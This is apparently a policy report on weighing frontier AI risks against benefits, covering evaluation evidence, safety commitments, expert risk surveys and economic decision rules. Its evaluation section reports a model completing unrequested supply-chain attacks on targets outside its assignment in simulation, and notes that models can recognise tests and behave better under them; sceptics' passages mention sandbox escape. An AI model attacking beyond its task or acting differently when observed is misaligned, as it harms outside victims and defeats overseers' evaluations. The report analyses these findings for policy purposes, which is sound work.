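These successes prove that Astra has the skills, at least with the tools and access the testers gave it. A failure would have proved much less, because Astra might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools. But the Critical definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the examples OpenAI published concern browser software and one operating system. The conclusion that Astra could do the same to many others is probably right, but it is based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

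UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute ran a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (automated filters for dangerous activity) switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. Astra completed one on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

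This result shows that Astra can carry out such an attack without being asked, and that doing so was not rare under those conditions. It doesn't show how often Astra would do so with the classifiers on or during ordinary office work, or whether a real security team would have stopped it. The 29.2% figure is therefore not the chance that a customer's agent will attack a stranger.

OpenAI's decoy test gave the opposite result. Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, never went for the decoys, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. Part of the difference may arise because UK AISI counted completed attacks, whereas OpenAI counted attempts. Counting only completed attacks makes a less skilled model look safer, since it fails more often. But that cannot explain why Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test and completed attacks in more than a quarter of runs in UK AISI's, so its behaviour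 must have depended heavily on the set-up. An official who had read only one of these results would have been badly misled about which model was safer.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

### How often an alarm is false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of the models in some class are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

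80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

Many people would guess 80% because they confuse the chance that the test flags a dangerous model with the chance that a flagged model is dangerous.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and testers apply it to the 575 flagged models. It flags 64 of the 80 dangerous ones and about 25 of the 495 safe ones, so a model that fails both tests is dangerous about 72% of the time. If a model fails the first test but passes the second, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 3%.

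If officials act only when both tests flag a model, they miss 36 of the 100 dangerous models, compared with 20 when they use one test alone. If they act when either test flags a model, they miss only 4, but they face about 965 false alarms, and only 9% of flagged models are dangerous. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed danger.

The gain shrinks quickly when the tests share a weakness. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, a model that fails both has only about a 21% chance of being dangerous. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark don't produce independent results. This is why a UK AISI test that differs from the developer's own is valuable, even when the results are hard to reconcile.

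In practice, nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure a test's error rates, and the 1% is only an assumption. If 20% of the models in the class were dangerous, the same flag would be right 80% of the time. The newest frontier models, with skills that no earlier model had, may well belong in a class like that. Even a 14% chance of catastrophe may justify a minor restriction that officials can lift in a week, while somebody runs the second test.

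### Acting before the proof arrives

Officials can't always wait for the second test, and when they can't, they face the same evidence dilemma as lawmakers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, acting early means relying on weak evidence, but strong evidence may not arrive until the harm occurs.

Advocates of conditional commitments reply that much of the argument can take place beforehand. A developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which considers how China could prepare, suggests that developers announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would call for a stronger response, and what security measures would follow. They would then run the tests and carry out the measures the results call for.

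People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arise can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. Deciding early also means that the company makes the decision before it has a finished product and impatient investors, and that its engineers have time to build the safeguards.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is fairly good evidence for writing thresholds in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused all internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the rating 25 days later. The pause was a sensible response to weak evidence because it was limited and reversible. Without a threshold already in place, OpenAI might have spent those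 weeks arguing about whether the results mattered.

The promise was much vaguer about when the company could go ahead again. In the post that confirmed the rating, OpenAI also said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and that it planned to release Astra soon. OpenAI had written the standard, run most of the published tests and judged for itself that it had passed.

### Commitments that changed in 2026

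A conditional commitment is only useful if it is still in force when the condition is met. Anthropic's commitment to pause training did not last that long. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into safety levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

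GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic turned some of its old requirements, including a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some promises make sense only if its competitors make them too. Otherwise, it argued, it would fall behind less careful companies and everyone would be less safe. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

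The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if other companies did not. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such promise from an AI company as worthless.

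The critics go too far, but they have the stronger argument on the main point. Competition in 2026 was predictable. A promise to pause was always going to hurt a company most when its rivals were close behind, which was also when people most needed the company to keep it. If a company can drop the promise because keeping it would hurt the business, outsiders should treat the promise as a statement of what the company currently intends.

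Anthropic replaced the pause with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. These produce checkable results. For example, one goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. In April the company also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. But the roadmap lists what the company hopes to build without specifying what it will stop doing if the work fails.

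The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The timing may be innocent, since nobody in 2023 could have foreseen every detail of how such models would work. The changes announced that month, such as tougher safeguards earlier in development, also made the rules stricter. Still, a company has the strongest reason to move a threshold when it has just reached it, so outsiders should compare the old and new texts closely.

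California's SB 53 makes that comparison easier. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. A company therefore risks a penalty if it ignores its framework, but it can avoid one by changing the framework first and explaining why.

By November, Anthropic was slowing down again, though no threshold had forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on safeguards. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended for the industry in an essay.

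That gap fits the argument Anthropic made in February that one company can be only so cautious on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore calls for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, although he still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Until such a law exists, anyone relying on a company's conditional promise should check whether its main competitors have made the same promise and whether anyone outside the company can declare that the condition has been met.

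## The evidence on benefits and harms

Restricting a dangerous model can interrupt useful work, such as doing research, writing software or repairing security flaws. Some of AI's benefits and harms already show up in trials, payroll records and crime reports. No AI catastrophe has happened, so officials have only forecasts of how likely one is.

### Medicine and science

The strongest medical evidence comes from systems much narrower than frontier models. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) on a randomised Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with an AI system found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a group of almost the same size screened without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, since some would never have harmed the patient. An order against a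 frontier model would not stop anyone from using this screening system.

Frontier models' contribution to medicine is harder to measure because they mostly help with early research, and a new drug then needs years of trials. The same help can also be dangerous. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. A filter that stops this kind of request therefore also holds back some medical research, though probably only a little if vetted laboratories can still get access.

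Results in mathematics are quicker to check. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) discusses the collection of AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the collection contains 722 papers from a model the company had not released, and OpenAI warned that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. A model can evidently provide some scientific benefits without being released to the public.

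Forecasters may have underestimated this progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI has since announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians confirm that the result settles the problem, AI will have reached this milestone fourteen years before 2040.

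### Productivity and jobs

Economists have their best data on software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

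Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain this by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. As an illustration, suppose output Y depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H, in a form that economists often use:

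Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, and A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output increases by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort could raise it by at most 26% unless people also did more.

Checking the code is one of those bottlenecks. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), he and colleagues followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated AI grew from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 changes the company used to handle, 11 had no human review, and it now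 handles 310, of which about 99 have none.

The AI-written code changes were larger than the others, and the company accepted them just as often. This is a benefit, but it is also a risk, because more security flaws will get through if an AI reviewer misses the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code.

Developers' impressions are a poor guide to whether AI makes them faster. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, although they believed it had sped them up. The tools have improved a lot since then, but Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to establish the current gain.

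The effect on employment is also disputed. In an August 2026 update to their study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Critics point out that interest rates rose and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree at about the time the first chatbots appeared. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the wider US labour market.

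These findings are compatible, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The Stanford team compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a firm doing badly overall. It's harder to rule out that firms short of money cut junior programmers first. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole 19% to it.

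### Cybercrime and persuasion

In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. AI caused only some of that increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert predicted losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the losses.

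AI also helps people defend their systems. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and 18 real ones. Today's models are much better at this. The experts who predicted high losses argued that attackers still have the advantage, because organisations keep using old systems and people still fall for tricks. They may well be right for the next few years, since an attacker can use a flaw immediately but a fix has to be installed on every affected computer.

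AI's ability to persuade people may matter as much as its ability to hack. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Charities and fraudsters could both use this skill. The experiments don't show that AI can swing an election, where voters hear many competing messages over months.

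### Electricity and climate

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption would have to grow by about 14% a year after 2025 to reach that level, slightly slower than its growth in 2025. These totals cover everything data centres do, including email and video as well as AI.

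The IEA estimated that generating this electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to about 300 million by 2035 in its main scenario. It also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, for example to run power grids and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035.

AI could cut emissions by nearly five times as much as data centres are projected to add, but the cut is much less certain. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas the cut depends on thousands of businesses and governments adopting tools that many have been slow to adopt. Cheaper energy services could also lead people to use more of them. In any case, the climate is a weak argument for or against restricting one frontier model. The cuts would come mostly from ordinary AI applications, and the restricted model's chips would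 probably be used for something else.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has asked about these risks since 2016. For the fourth round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

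The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead questions a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). In May and June 2026 it asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and separately about a far smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises an earlier FRI tournament that covered catastrophes from every cause.

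*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasoning and then revise. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) gives the definition of catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

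| Survey | When | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI; no deadline | 10% |
| FRI, experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| FRI, experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% and 70% |
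| FRI tournament, experts and superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from any cause, by 2100 | 6% and 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues, experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years | Over 5% for each of the 24 risks |

Every row is easy to misquote. The 10% in the AI Impacts survey includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The 62% is mostly a forecast of accidents and crimes, because the panel thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes. The Delphi definition treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equivalent, although US cybercrime at its 2025 level would cost more than $100 billion over five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe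 over five years "intolerable". However, people might tolerate a financial loss much more readily than mass death.

A low response rate is a serious problem. About 760 respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. The share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from about 4%, if every nonrespondent put the risk lower, to 96%, if every nonrespondent agreed with them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey cannot show where the true share lies. Portfolio adds that researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

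AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by obscuring the topic in its invitations, paying respondents and sending many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. These steps cannot stop people from dropping out because they object to the questions once they see them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read an earlier round and declined to answer because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

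Selecting people by their interest in the subject has a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard before a talk on AI risk. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. However, the interviewers found their subjects through their own contacts and spoke disproportionately to safety staff.

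Small changes in a question's wording can also produce very different answers. The AI Impacts respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that respondents were not answering from one consistent view of the future.

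Some low estimates of the risk depend on governments responding. Several FRI forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low numbers are therefore a poor argument against such rules, because the forecasts partly depend on governments adopting them.

Past accuracy does not show whom to believe either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Yet the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed sixfold. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says that questions due to resolve by 2030 will help it compare short-term accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. The forecasts for 2100 would still be untested.

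Even people who give high estimates of the risk admit how uncertain they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers a 10% chance of extinction within a decade reasonable but says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Sceptics also question how a clever model would kill a population. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, adds that making a pathogen takes many delicate steps in the right order, and one mistake can ruin the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter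 AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. On recursive self-improvement, Klainerman accepts that some systems can already test changes to themselves, but argues that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of extinction, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. Researchers can separately test many of the steps that could lead to extinction, including whether a model can escape a sandbox or give useful help with a pathogen. For an official deciding about one model this week, tests of that model are far more useful than any survey.

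### Who gains and who bears the risk

The people who profit from a model are often not the people it might harm. OpenAI learned from its hacking test in July, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't have to pay for such costs will tend to release models sooner and test them less than it would if it did.

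AI can benefit some people in a workplace while harming others. An employer gets more software, but each reviewer has twice as much to check. Experienced staff may benefit from tools that reduce job openings for beginners. Outside the workplace, families living near a new data centre may face higher electricity bills for a service used mostly by people elsewhere.

Rapid progress could also shift political power. If AI advances rapidly, FRI's median expert put the chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected little change. Forecasters who worried most about this thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

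Restrictions on AI can harm people who had no say in them. A patient with an incurable disease may accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would, and someone in a country with few doctors may gain more from a good medical AI model than someone in London. Human extinction would kill them too, so they have reasons to want AI developed both quickly and carefully.

### Losing one model for weeks, or progress for years

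When a model is restricted briefly, users usually lose much less than its total value, because most can switch to the next best model. Suppose a model raises a software team's output by 30% and an older model raises it by 20%. If officials withdraw the newer model for six weeks, the team loses about 8% of its output over that period (10/130), or a little over two working days' output.

Some users lose far more, such as a hospital that has built a service on one model and has no tested replacement, or a security team that needs the strongest model to repair a flaw before attackers find it. Officials can reduce these losses with exemptions, which are much easier to arrange for a restriction lasting weeks than for one imposed overnight with no preparation.

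Slowing the whole field is different because people can't switch to a better model if nobody has built one. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay caused by slower research would lead to 200,000 deaths that the treatment could have prevented. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody would know which patients it would have saved.

A slowdown would not take away the models people already have. Evidence from software suggests that much of the value of current tools is still unused because people have not yet reorganised their work around them. Training workers and checking the models' output better could produce gains for years even if frontier models stopped improving. The strongest counterargument is that later models might remove these bottlenecks, for instance by reviewing code more reliably than people can.

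The FRI's figures put the risk of catastrophe at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, but the difference does not measure how much a slowdown law would reduce the risk. The slow scenario assumes that AI everywhere is still only a capable assistant in 2030, whereas a law might slow careful companies while others continued. It might also give everyone time to prepare. In June the institute said its next survey would cover AI's benefits, so the estimates of catastrophe had no matching estimates of what rapid progress would achieve.

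### Present harms and future ones

Some critics think attention to catastrophic risks crowds out attention to harms people already suffer, such as fraud, surveillance, biased decisions and lost work. Lawmakers have limited time, and a company may prefer a debate about hypothetical superintelligence to one about the product it sells today. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday scenarios are "sci-fi" and help AI labs recruit.

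Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public concern, but not about how legislatures divide their time or foundations their money, which are limited in a way that concern is not.

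Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those surveyed, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, yet nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down. Most thought the main risks would come from how people use AI. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and not random.

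Many measures against catastrophe would also help with present harms. An incident-reporting system can warn a hospital about an ordinary software failure as well as a rogue agent. Independent testers can check whether a model makes biased decisions as well as whether it helps people develop weapons. Whistleblower protections can help an employee who discovers that a product harms children as well as one who discovers that model weights have been stolen.

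Other measures serve only one purpose. Stronger security for model weights doesn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, and requiring employers to explain such rejections won't stop a pathogen. If an agency must assign all ten of its inspectors to one of these problems, it has to neglect the other. The critics' argument is strongest when applied to budgets and staff, and much weaker as a reason to leave a dangerous model running while officials deal with something else.

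## Methods for weighing risk against benefit

Officials who have estimated a model's benefits and dangers still need a way to compare them. The usual method compares the cost of a restriction with the loss it would prevent on average. This works well for decisions such as a short suspension, but less well when the loss could be human extinction, when waiting would bring better information, or when nobody can say how likely the harm is. Economists and philosophers have proposed other rules for those cases.

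### The action threshold

The basic calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that the harm happens if officials do nothing;
- L, the size of the harm;
- e, the share of the expected harm that the restriction would avert;
- C, the cost of the restriction.

On average, a restriction is worthwhile if p × e × L is greater than C. Officials should therefore act if

p > C / (e × L).

Suppose a short suspension costs $2 billion and gives the developer time for repairs that would avert half of a $1 trillion loss. The suspension is worth its cost if the probability of that loss without it is above 2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. These inputs are only illustrative, and the threshold changes a great deal when they change.

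| Cost of suspension | Share averted | Size of loss | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $20 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 4% |
| $2 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 4% |
| $20 billion | 10% | $100 billion | 200% |

No probability can reach 200%, so in the last case the suspension would be a mistake even if the disaster were certain.

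Here p is the chance of a disaster, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example of a safety test, a flagged model had a 14% chance of being dangerous, but a dangerous model may never cause a disaster. If it had a 2% chance of causing one before the developer repaired it, p would be 14% × 2%, or 0.28%, which is below the 0.4% threshold. If that chance were 10%, p would be 1.4%, well above the threshold.

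The share averted, e, is often the least reliable estimate. If attackers can switch to an equally good model, e is close to zero. It can be negative, for instance if users move to a less careful developer, and then no value of p justifies the restriction.

A measure can also pass the test without being the best one available. Suppose a filter on dangerous requests costs $200 million and averts 30% of the loss. If p is 0.5%, the filter has an expected net gain of $1.3 billion, compared with $500 million for the suspension. The suspension is the better choice only if p is above 0.9%, when averting an extra 20% of the loss is worth more than the extra $1.8 billion it costs.

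### Counting lives

Officials can include deaths in L by giving each life a monetary value. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, 100,000 deaths count as a loss of $1 trillion.

When there are lives on both sides, officials can compare them directly. Suppose that slowing the whole field of AI by a year means forgoing 6 million lives that better medicine would have saved. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

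6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

The figure of 6 million is invented and probably generous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That comes to 62 million a year, so a year's progress in AI would have to prevent about a tenth of all deaths to save 6 million people. The break-even point would fall to 0.0075 percentage points if that progress saved only 600,000 people, and rise to 0.78 if it prevented every death.

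Counting years of life instead of lives also lowers the original 0.075 to about 0.019, if the patients would have gained 10 years each and the average living person has about 40 left.

### Attitudes to risk

Both calculations value a gamble at its average outcome, though few people think that way about their own lives or savings. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) worked out how much this matters when the gamble is on human survival.

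In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. For every future year at stake, running the AI for one more year therefore brings an expected loss worth 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a gain of 10%. People should carry on as long as

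v < g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, v increases because extra money matters less to them. How fast it increases depends on their aversion to risk, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and γ at 1, people in this example should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

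Jones then considered a one-time risk of extinction when people start using the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| Aversion to risk (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For risk-averse people, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra danger, but longer lives justify a lot. In this calculation, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they would lose to extinction.

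The 29% figure doesn't by itself justify releasing a model with that much risk. Jones compares using AI immediately with never using it, and he points out that waiting may be better if the risk can still come down. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the calculation to include a decision to pause. An August 2025 update reported a coding error, and the corrected code makes a pause the best choice in some cases. The 10% growth rate is also five times the historical American average, and slower growth would justify less risk.

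### Spending money to make AI safer

Society can also pay to reduce the risk without giving up the technology. In his later paper, Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

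How much to spend also depends on whether the money works. If s is the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses deliberately low figures. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and the rest of an average life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 0.018, or about 1.8% of national income.

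Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. He assumes that half of a 1% risk is removable, and that spending a full year's income would remove half of that half. Spending 15.8% a year for the decade would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the money achieved too little. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact right number.

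These results support spending far more than a token amount, if the spending reduces risk at all. They are a poor guide to the size of the budget, because nobody has measured how much risk an extra billion dollars of safety research removes. The benefit of a pause is similarly uncertain, since a pause without safety work may not reduce the risk.

### Waiting in order to learn

People can also reduce a risk by finding out more about it before they commit themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied an economy in which each industry can switch to a new, faster-growing technology. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it only when the current yearly gain is greater than

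μ × λ × q × (the loss from being unable to switch back).

Here μ is the chance that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and q is the chance that the industry gets stuck. In the numerical example these are 20%, 5% a year and 50%, so the yearly gain must be more than 0.5% of the possible loss. The least dangerous industries therefore adopt the technology first, and all industries have adopted it after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because faster improvement also makes the eventual damage larger. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead shortens the time to full adoption.

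Acemoglu and Lensman picked the inputs for illustration, so the 40 years is not a forecast. A more useful result for officials is that the estimated risk falls slowly while no disaster occurs. With these numbers, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to only 19.2%, and after ten such years it is still about 13%. A month without a disaster after a model's release is therefore very weak evidence that the model is safe.

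In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. But they assume that society learns just as fast whether many industries use the technology or none do. They accept that early use could teach people more, which would be a reason for small trials.

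In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback, because whoever makes it can no longer change it in light of what they learn later. This applies to a developer who publishes a model's weights, whose release can't be undone.

Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion, but there is a 5% chance that it enables attacks costing $150 billion. The average gain from publishing now is $2.5 billion, so publishing now is better than never publishing. Now suppose a three-month delay costs $1 billion and gives testers time to run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the developer publishes only after a pass, the average gain rises to $6.6 billion, so keeping open the option not to publish is worth $4.1 billion.

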